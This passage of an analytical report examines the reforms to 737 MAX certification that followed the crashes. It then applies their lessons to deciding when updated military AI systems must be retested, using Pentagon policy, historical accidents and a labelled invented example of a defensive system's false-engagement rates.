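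The simulator tests used two-pilot crews from Boeing and from US and foreign airlines that flew the MAX, chosen with the pilots' experience, license and role in mind. This was a clear improvement on tests by a few Boeing pilots. Engineers also measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the trim wheel, and Boeing used flight tests to check its calculations of the force needed.

In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union finished evaluating the new training at Gatwick Airport, near London. The FAA then required every US airline pilot to complete special training, including time in a simulator, before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

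Starting in spring 2019, an advisory board reviewed the proposed fixes. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the board's members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transportation research center and the FAA, and none had worked on the original certification. The board delivered its final report the day before the FAA lifted the grounding. The European Union's regulator, EASA, conducted its own extended design review rather than relying only on the FAA's conclusions, and summarized it in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

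The Senate Commerce Committee's staff raised the most serious challenge to the testing, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one FAA simulator test of pilots' reaction times. The FAA replied in December 2020 that it was reviewing the committee's report, that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations, and that it was confident the required design changes had addressed the safety problems.

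That reply did not settle whether Boeing had influenced the test. The finding weakens the case for the new MCAS less than it would have weakened the case for the old one, because the new design should remain safe even if pilots react slowly. It does more damage to confidence in the FAA. If an agency test pilot went along with Boeing during such a closely watched review, having FAA staff do the work does not guarantee independence.

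### The duty to disclose

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* became law on 27 December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act requires major changes in how the FAA certifies airliners, after Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate certification work.

Under the Act, the FAA must require manufacturers to give the agency itself, regardless of what it has delegated, the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must also report any handling problem that would break the rules without a software correction, any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and the related safety assessments. MCAS meets the first two descriptions regardless of its hazard rating, so Boeing could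 not have avoided the duty by rating a false activation as major or by describing MCAS as part of the older speed trim system.

The duty continues during development, when a manufacturer must disclose any new information or design change that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to report in March 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, no longer needed a high g-force and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. It would probably also have had to report the simulator result for a pilot who took ten seconds to react. The FAA must set several points during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system novel. The manuals must describe such a system and what to do if it malfunctions, so the FAA could not agree to remove that description.

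A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A single fine would be a weak deterrent, since Boeing had risked owing Southwest as much for every MAX it delivered to the airline. But several omissions could bring several fines, and the FAA can also refuse a certificate. If someone with an airline pilot's license knowingly makes a false statement about these matters while acting for a manufacturer, the FAA must revoke the license.

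Because the Act's duty to disclose is limited by the words "knowingly" and "materially", it works less well for a change whose danger the manufacturer has underestimated than for one the manufacturer understands and would rather not mention. Boeing's engineers seem to have sincerely believed that the redesign did not make the hazard worse. The FAA could still argue under the Act that such a large change was material, but it would first have to learn of the change.

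Congress required manufacturers of derivative aircraft to list all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start of certification. Such a document would have made MCAS easier to find, but it could not have covered the 2016 redesign, which came almost four years after Boeing applied.

### Limits on delegation and on assumptions about pilots

The Act also bars the FAA from delegating the compliance findings or the review of the safety assessment for any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the agency has checked and validated the assumptions about human behavior. Routine tasks are exempt. The Act sets no fine for violations because the restriction applies to the FAA, not the manufacturer.

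Under the Act, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds before letting Boeing's employees review the stabilizer's safety assessment. This requirement is well aimed, because the hazard rating depended on that assumption. But once the FAA has validated the assumptions, it may delegate the rest, and the Act does not expressly require a second check if the design then changes. The FAA could have validated the four-second assumption for a 0.6-degree MCAS command and delegated the remaining work before Boeing raised the command limit.

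The restriction also depends on someone recognizing that a failure could be hazardous. Boeing had given MCAS a hazardous rating in part of the flight envelope, so the restriction would have applied to it. A system that a manufacturer rated only as major throughout the envelope might avoid the restriction unless the FAA questioned the rating.

By 2026 the FAA was keeping much of this work rather than delegating it. When it certified the MAX 7, the smallest model, on 3 August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. That is the agency's own account, and it does not show how much Boeing's representatives did.

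### Protecting Boeing's representatives

Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft has needed the FAA's approval for each new authorized representative. The agency has 30 days to decide and can withdraw an approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. Previously, Boeing chose its representatives and the FAA only oversaw the choice.

The Act also bars supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a representative's work for the FAA, for instance by making threats or assigning conflicting duties. Supervisors who do so face civil fines. Neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may prohibit representatives from talking to the agency's staff. This reverses procedures that required Boeing's representatives to go through their own managers first.

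Congress also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its ODA. The law called for 24 panel members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, labor unions and other companies with delegated powers, along with independent experts and a lawyer. Each recommendation needed the support of 18 members, which made it hard to dismiss as one faction's view. The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days but did not name its members until January 2023, about two years late.

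The panel's February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and found that many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures, which kept changing. Boeing had reorganized its ODA so that representatives reported less directly to the managers whose work they checked. The panel considered this an improvement, but the risk of retaliation through pay and furlough rankings remained. The ban on interference is harder to enforce against such retaliation because a poor ranking can have an innocent explanation.

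The FAA has also been slow to enforce protections, and in 2024 it had a backlog of unresolved allegations of undue pressure. The Act gave the FAA the power to limit, suspend or end Boeing's ODA after reviewing the panel's findings, but in May 2025 the agency renewed the authorization for three years. The FAA (2025) said its inspectors would watch whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

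### Assessing changes to the whole aircraft

To address the 2016 redesign most directly, Congress used the Act to tell the FAA to write regulations on safety assessments. These must require the manufacturer of a derivative airliner to assess each significant design change, considering its effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must also update the assessment for each later significant change and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. The FAA decides which changes are significant. The Act does not set a special fine for breaching this duty, but a manufacturer that fails to show compliance cannot get its certificate.

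Congress gave the FAA two years to issue the regulations. The agency published its main new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024, 20 months after the deadline. The rule sets the established limits on how likely major, hazardous and catastrophic failures may be, and forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic one. It also limits reliance on systems that can fail unnoticed until a second failure occurs.

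Much of this was already normal practice. For example, FAA guidance had long barred designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and the rule put that ban into the general regulation for aircraft systems. This strengthens the agency's position in a dispute. But the ban would not necessarily have stopped Boeing from using one vane for MCAS, because Boeing had rated a false activation as major, not catastrophic. The rule also does little to settle when a manufacturer must redo an assessment. The accompanying guidance calls for updates "as necessary", which is again a matter of judgment.

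The Act also required the FAA to work toward a Changed Product Rule that has reviewers evaluate changes in the context of the whole aircraft. The FAA has not finished this work, and the inspector general's recommendation to update the rule remains open.

### Cockpit alerts and the cost of delay

The industry's strongest argument against the new requirements was about cockpit alerts. Congress originally barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner model after December 2022 without a modern alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to handle first. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. It argued that pilots who switched between MAX models would be safer if all of them had the same alerts, and that redesigning the cockpit for two models would be expensive and slow.

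In December 2022 Congress partly relented, limiting the requirement to aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020. This exempted both models. In return, Congress required two smaller improvements across the whole MAX fleet. One is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds a "synthetic" value that a computer estimates from other data. The other is a means for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. CAPA, an aviation analysis firm, reports that Congress planned for Boeing to pay for the retrofit.

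Boeing's argument about consistency is reasonable, since pilots do make mistakes when similar cockpits behave differently. But Boeing's wish to keep the MAX like the previous 737 was also one reason for MCAS. The exception Boeing had won for the older alerts on the first MAX models made the next exception easier to defend. The compromise did at least improve the aircraft already in service, which the original requirement would not have changed.

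The deadlines depend on the date the FAA certified the MAX 10. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any MAX without the improvements from one year after that date, and airlines may not fly one without them from three years after it. Every delay to the MAX 10 therefore delayed the retrofit. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the final deadline is in October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash. Until then, a faulty vane on an unmodified MAX can still set off a false stall warning that the crew has no simple way to silence, though it should no longer make MCAS push the nose down.

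### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and received its certificate more than eight years later. AIN's *FAA Finally Issues Type Certificate For Boeing 737 Max Airliner* (2026) says the approval came about seven years later than expected. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) says the new legal requirements significantly prolonged the process. Boeing's airliner chief, Stephanie Pope, blamed technical challenges, the pandemic and "the transition to new certification processes", according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

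The delay in certifying the MAX 10 was expensive, and airlines had to wait for aircraft they had planned their fleets around. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that when the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 1,555 orders for it from more than 30 customers, over 30% of its outstanding MAX orders.

It is hard to say how much of this delay the Act caused. Some of the time went to fixing the MAX's engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Any sound process should have caught this fault, and the FAA required Boeing to redesign the system before it would certify the MAX 7. It also required updates to the flight control software and the crew alerts. The time spent on these changes went toward making the aircraft safer, not just toward paperwork. A fairer criticism is that the FAA issued its own rules and guidance late,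 so Boeing had to work through part of the process while the requirements were still changing.

Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements, including those for safety assessments and human factors. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 test flights and more than 2,060 flight hours by late July. The FAA approved the aircraft 12 weeks later. All four MAX models now have certificates, according to Haynes's *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (2026).

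Shortly before the approval, the FAA had to decide whether a software problem that affected automatic navigation during some missed approaches, in which a crew breaks off a landing, was a safety concern. It determined that it was not and let certification continue. This is a small but encouraging contrast with 2016, because the agency knew about the problem and made its own decision about it before certifying the aircraft. Airlines have not yet flown the MAX 10, so it is too early to know whether the new process has produced a safer design.

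### Powers returned to Boeing

While the FAA was tightening its control over design work, it gave Boeing back some authority over production. An airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. On 29 September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them, alternating weeks with the agency.

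The alternating weeks allowed a rough comparison between Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors. If Boeing's representatives had been more lenient, FAA inspectors should have found more problems in the weeks when they did the work themselves. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings from the two groups over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency argued that its inspectors would be more useful earlier in production, where they can catch a fault before workers build over it.

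The comparison is reasonable evidence about Boeing's final inspections, although the FAA did not publish the underlying numbers with its announcement, and Boeing's staff knew who was responsible for inspections each week. It does not show how Boeing judges design changes. The two aircraft that crashed had airworthiness certificates, and an inspector who compared them with the approved design would have found the version of MCAS that the FAA had certified.

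## Who decides whether an updated military AI system is tested again

In the US military, the office that builds or buys an AI system usually judges first whether an update needs new testing. Senior officials and independent testers get involved if that office considers the update large enough, or if they were already watching the system. Boeing similarly judged its own change to MCAS in March 2016, before the responsible FAA office knew about it.

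An update can take several forms. Developers may retrain a model on new data, connect it to a new sensor or change the threshold at which it reports a target. Commanders may use the same software in a new place or against new targets. Even changing one number can matter a great deal. Suppose a system scans 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which belong to the enemy, and its developers lower the confidence it needs to report a vehicle as a target. The figures below are invented for illustration.

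| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles reported | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Other vehicles wrongly reported | 10 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 62% | 28% |

The developers could truthfully call this an improvement, because the system finds three more enemy vehicles. But it also makes about five times as many false reports, which now outnumber the correct ones. Whether anyone retests the system may depend on which of these facts the developers mention when they describe the update.

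### When a weapon needs a new senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier version's and the changes take it outside what the officials approved.

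This list is broader than the FAA's rule for derivative aircraft, because it covers how and where people use a weapon as well as what engineers change. The 2016 redesign extended MCAS to low speeds, so a similar rule would have given someone a clear reason to ask about the change. But the Army, Navy or other service responsible for a weapon submits it for review only after deciding that a difference is substantial. The wording of the first approval also matters. A service could add a new type of tank as a target if officials had approved the weapon for use against armored vehicles in general, but not if they had approved it for only two named types.

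The review dates from 2012, but in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it for urgent military need. A provision of a defense act, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the secretary to give notice of such waivers. But if a service wrongly concludes that its weapon needs no review, it needs no waiver, and the secretary has no notice to give.

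Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt.

A weapon can lose its exemption without any change to its code. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the defense company Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to authorize each attack. If a commander dropped that step, the Altius would become an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, but a process that only tracks new software versions would not detect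 the change.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews afterward. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the revision the memorandum's pivotal near-term result. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. Congress may also set rules. A Senate panel approved its own in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

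### Who sets the criteria for retesting

Most updates will probably not need a senior review. For these, the program manager, who runs the development and purchase of a system, has the most influence over whether the system is tested again. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do operational testing of AI systems, which means testing them in realistic conditions with the people who will use them. It requires program managers to write a plan for the period after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must also include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing.

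This is better than the process Boeing followed. A manager who has written down that a new sensor triggers a test will find it harder to call one a minor change later, when a deadline is close. But the manual leaves the choice of criteria largely to the program, whose manager has schedule and cost targets to meet. A manager who expects frequent updates has a reason to choose criteria that would send few of them back for testing.

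The manual is stricter about how to test. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, record how the model has changed between versions, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. The manual notes that training a model several times on the same data can produce different models, so results from the old version may be weak evidence about a retrained one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational testing in general, requires testers who reuse earlier data to check whether later hardware or software changes have affected it.

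Starting again is expensive. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the probability that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is:

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the developers then retrain the model, the testers may need another 3,000. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests testing systems continuously and certifying them for particular tasks. Certification by task could make some updates easier to classify, because a system that takes on a new task clearly lacks a certificate for it. It would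 help less when a retrained model does the same task differently.

A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers software written with AI's help. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Programs must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used. Each part of the department sets its own risk requirements for each AI capability, checks performance before deployment and monitors it afterward.

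The records would help an investigator work out what each version did, which was difficult with MCAS. The rule on human approval is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only if someone first recognizes that a function is critical to safety. The FAA's acting administrator described MCAS as critical to safety only after both crashes. The rule, as Harper describes it, also doesn't require the human reviewer to be independent of the team that made the change.

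These policies may not fully cover a language model that recommends targets. The 2023 directive covers weapons, not software that only advises people. The AI test manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until methods for testing them mature. The general instruction on operational testing still applies if the department buys the model through its acquisition system, but without the manual's specific requirements for AI. This gap is serious because AI is already advising on the steps before a strike in the war in Iran, according to Just Security. The White House has ordered that standard methods for testing AI in national security be ready by early October 2026, and these could eventually fill the gap.

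### Independent testers after the 2025 cuts

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), chooses which systems to oversee. For those systems, it approves operational test plans, reports on the results to the defense secretary and decides on exceptions to the AI test manual. The services' own test agencies carry out the tests, and acquisition officials decide whether to go ahead with a system.

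If a system is on DOT&E's list, someone outside the program can see its test strategy and object to weak criteria for retesting. For other systems, the decision stays largely within the service that wants the system. The service's test agency is separate from the program office, but both answer to the same leaders.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left the office with 46 staff, about half as many as before and almost the same number as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. A summary of the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) puts the expected savings at more than $300 million a year. Jones's *After DOT&E* describes the aims as greater agility, less bureaucratic friction and a focus on core legal duties.

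This has some merit. An office that examined every model update would delay useful fixes, and the services' agencies do most of the testing anyway. But the cuts did not reduce the office's duties. The instruction that describes its role dates from December 2024, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no newer version. With fewer people to do the same work, DOT&E has to be more selective about what it examines. To choose well, it needs accurate descriptions from the programs, which the FAA did not have from Boeing when it assessed MCAS.

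Testers would have more influence if they joined a program earlier, because they could help write the criteria for retesting before the program was under pressure to meet a delivery date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies. It wanted testers to help shape acquisition strategies, and repeated testing with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

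### Suppliers that can change a model in use

The supplier of a commercial AI model may be able to change it without involving the program office. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it, adjust its filters or rewrite its standing instructions without installing anything on a military computer. If the military runs its own copy on a closed network, the supplier can only offer a new version, which someone in the military has to install.

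Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the previous administration's policy had no such provision.

This should make it harder for a supplier to change a model without telling anyone, but it still depends on the supplier recognizing that a change is material. The 2020 aircraft certification law has the same weakness. A company might treat a new filter as routine because it does not know that a military unit relied on the model's old behavior, especially if the unit's work is secret. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing of AI systems, but it does not name the official who approves a modification or require new tests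 before approval.

The government's concern about suppliers is clearest in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood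 in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning supports the government's wish to control changes to the models it uses, but it does not settle who should test a changed model. The court was concerned with a supplier that might alter a model against the government's wishes. The problem with MCAS was different. Boeing wanted the change and nobody at the FAA objected, but neither organization examined its effects properly. A government veto over updates guards against changes the government doesn't want, but it does little to ensure that the changes it accepts are properly examined.

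The veto could also slow repairs. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier worried about losing its contract might hesitate to warn that a model is unsuitable for a particular use, even if the warning is purely technical.

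### Earlier military software accidents

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents with military software often begin years before combat, when contractors design a system with little input from the people who will use it. Ding, a political scientist, compared this theory with two older ones. According to one, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems with closely linked parts, while the other says well-trained organizations with a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding used process tracing, which compares the steps each theory predicts with the evidence from a case. The evidence came from declassified documents, archived discussions among software experts, and interviews with contractors and officials. The study covers three sets of accidents and one success.

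| Case | What happened | Problem or strength in the software's development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot air defense, 2003 | Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, with three deaths | The system was poor at telling friend from foe, as exercises had shown |
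| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | The destroyer hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors | Touch screens replaced mechanical throttles without advice from the Navy's human factors experts |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | The US Air Force used planning software to help fly out more than 120,000 people | Developers made several fixes within 12 hours, with feedback from users |

The Patriot case shows the limits of a rule that only requires retesting. Operational tests had revealed that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radar, but the Army fielded it without correcting the fault or covering it in operator training. The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes had also gone through tests in which crews could guess where and when a threat would appear. Government auditors also found that the tested version differed from the one in service, as with MCAS.

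An earlier Patriot failure supports the opposite concern, that updates can come too late. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Their assumption about users was as important, and as poorly supported, as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

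Ding recommends developing software in short cycles with constant feedback from users. That would probably expose more bad assumptions, but it also produces more updates, each of which needs a decision about retesting. Ding accepts that a failure in the Kabul software would have been less serious than in the other cases, and that this approach may not suit nuclear command systems. All the cases are American, and only one is a success, so the study cannot show how often traditional development produces safe software.

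Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes a different remedy in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Cummings argues that operators under time pressure have little real control, citing the US fighters that shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. One government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed. Cummings would instead have people certify weapons in advance. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate, and the manufacturers and military services would have to prove that the weapon could identify such a target better than a human. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

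Cummings's proposal would avoid Boeing's mistake of relying on people to react quickly, and manufacturers who could be held liable would have more reason to look for faults. But Cummings does not explain what happens to a certificate when the developers update the weapon. The FAA had certified the MAX based partly on an outdated analysis. A certificate for an AI weapon would need to specify which version it covers and which changes would invalidate it.

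Neither Cummings nor Ding discusses the 737 MAX, although both wrote after the crashes. Ding cautions that lessons from civilian fields such as airline transport may not carry over to the military, which must weigh safety against combat effectiveness.

### Differences from civil aviation

Ding's caution is justified, because the FAA does not buy the airliners it certifies, whereas the Defense Department writes the requirements for a weapon, pays for it, tests it and approves it. Having all these roles can make the department more careful, since its own people will depend on the system, and the Air Force's tanker did have a safer MCAS than the MAX. But the officials who approve an update may also be under pressure to deliver it, and the people most at risk from a targeting error may be foreign civilians, who have no say in the decision.

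Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Congressional staff obtained Boeing's internal records on the MAX and published much of what they learned, but outsiders are unlikely to get similar access to a classified weapon. Military inquiries also tend to focus on the crew. According to Ding, the official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

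The FAA could ground the MAX for 20 months because airlines had other aircraft. A military under attack may have no substitute for a flawed system, and people can die if an update arrives late. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Faster approval is reasonable when enemy drones are changing quickly, but it leaves less time to notice when a seemingly small update makes a large change.

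An enemy can also make old test results unreliable even if the software hasn't changed. If opponents change their camouflage or learn to jam a sensor, a model may start to fail at a task it used to do well. Under Pentagon policy, new countermeasures may be a reason for another senior review, and testers should detect when the data a system receives begins to drift. The MAX offers little guidance here because angle-of-attack vanes fail more or less at random, and their service record was a fair predictor of how often they would fail. But an enemy who learns which false reading sets off a weapon can produce it on purpose, as often as is useful.

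## Tests for classifying a change, applied to a military AI update

When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, its engineers considered whether a failure would now be worse and concluded that it would not. They might have concluded otherwise if they had first had to answer narrower questions with evidence. The case suggests seven such questions that a developer of military AI could also ask before calling an update minor.

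### Lessons others have drawn

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI companies. It draws on Boeing's survey of its authorized representatives to argue that auditors must be independent third parties, because a company's self-assessment is unreliable when employees feel pressure not to raise concerns.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, that when an organization departs from a safety norm and nothing bad happens, people gradually come to see the departure as normal. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers produce fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation of systems, whatever the record of the previous one, and answer safety objections in writing.

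MCAS fits this pattern only partly. Boeing redesigned the software before any airline had flown the MAX, so no one could be reassured by an uneventful service record. Boeing's engineers misjudged one change within a few months, whereas NASA's engineers grew used to a danger over years. The two papers are more useful for deciding who should check a developer's judgment than for deciding what to ask about a particular update.

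The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers describe any functional change to the FAA as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard rating. It also recommended that they justify the reaction time they assume for each failure, considering all the failure's other effects in the cockpit.

### Seven questions

Five of the seven questions below adapt published recommendations, though no investigator published the list itself. The other two, on repetition and the assessed baseline, are inferences from the case, as is applying all seven to military AI.

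| Question | What happened with MCAS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system do more without a human command? | The limit on one command rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Joint Authorities Technical Review, on functional changes |
| Can it act in more situations? | It gained low speeds and lost the g-force condition | Joint Authorities Technical Review, on functional changes |
| Does it rely on an input that nobody changed? | It used one vane at a time, carried over from the 737 NG | Joint Authorities Technical Review, on "areas affecting a change" |
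| Does the hazard rating depend on a human response, and has anyone measured it? | Boeing assumed a response within four seconds | Joint Authorities Technical Review, on reaction times |
| Can the action repeat? | MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot trimmed | Inference |
| How far is this version from the last one assessed? | The failure analysis covered Revision C, but the FAA certified Revision E | Inference |
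| Who outside the team sees the answers? | Boeing has no record of giving the FAA its coordination sheets | *Frontier AI Auditing*; Barkett and colleagues |

An update that gets a worrying answer can still be classed as minor, but the developer first has to show why the old hazard rating still holds.

Authority is easy to overlook in software that only advises people. Suppose a program ranks possible targets and its developers change the screen to show only the top one. The model is the same, but it now has more influence over what the operator does. Changes that widen the conditions for action, such as lowering a confidence threshold or removing a second check, are just as easy to overlook.

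Inputs need attention because a source can be good enough for one purpose but not another, as was true of the angle-of-attack vane. A map database accurate enough for planning a route may be too old for deciding which buildings are occupied.

Nuclear power offers a useful model for testing the human response. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), inspectors checked that plant operators could complete urgent actions in the time the safety analysis allowed. They could ask for a simulator demonstration. To make the review impartial, they tried to keep the chosen actions confidential, whereas Boeing's test pilots knew in advance which failure to expect.

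Repetition matters because an operator who can easily reject one false alarm may not cope with ten in a minute. The baseline matters because small changes compound. If each of ten releases raises a system's false alarms by 10%, no release differs much from the one before, but the tenth produces 2.6 times as many false alarms as the version that testers assessed.

### An invented update to a defensive system

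Imagine a system that watches for incoming missiles and drones and proposes to fire at them. It fires unless an operator vetoes the proposal within a set time. Some proposals are false, because the target is really a friendly or civilian aircraft. All the numbers in this example are invented. The rate of wrongful engagements is:

wrongful engagements per hour = false proposals per hour × share that the operator fails to veto

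The version that testers assessed makes one false proposal every 50 hours on average, and operators fail to veto 1% of false proposals. One team then makes the detector more sensitive so that it will catch small drones, which raises the rate to one false proposal every 10 hours. Another team shortens the time operators have to veto a proposal, because newer missiles arrive faster, and operators now fail to veto 20% of false proposals.

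| Version | False proposals per hour | Share not vetoed | Wrongful engagements per hour | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 0.02 | 1% | 0.0002 | 5,000 hours |
| New detector only | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Shorter veto time only | 0.02 | 20% | 0.004 | 250 hours |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | 50 hours |

Together, the changes make wrongful engagements a hundred times more frequent. A system running around the clock would go from one wrongful engagement about every seven months to one about every two days.

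Each team could honestly call its own change modest, but each relied on a number that the other was changing. The detector team could argue that false proposals are still rare, at one every ten hours, and that operators veto 99% of them. The team that shortened the veto time could argue that it had removed only a few seconds, and that operators face a false proposal only once in 50 hours.

Several of the questions would expose the problem. The detector now reacts to weaker signals, so the system acts in more situations, and the shorter veto time gives it more authority. The 1% figure came from operators who had longer to decide. The rating now depends on how operators respond in the shorter time, which nobody has measured. If the teams released their changes a month apart and compared each with the previous release, one would report a fivefold increase and the other a twentyfold increase.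 They would see the full hundredfold increase only by comparing the new system with the assessed version.

The formula treats the operator's share as fixed, which is optimistic. More false proposals could tire operators, make them rush, or lead them to distrust the system and veto proposals that identify real threats.

The Patriot air defense system's friendly-fire incidents in 2003 suggest that a veto can be weak protection. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US military sent Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Heavy air traffic can therefore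 make a system more dangerous without any change to its software.

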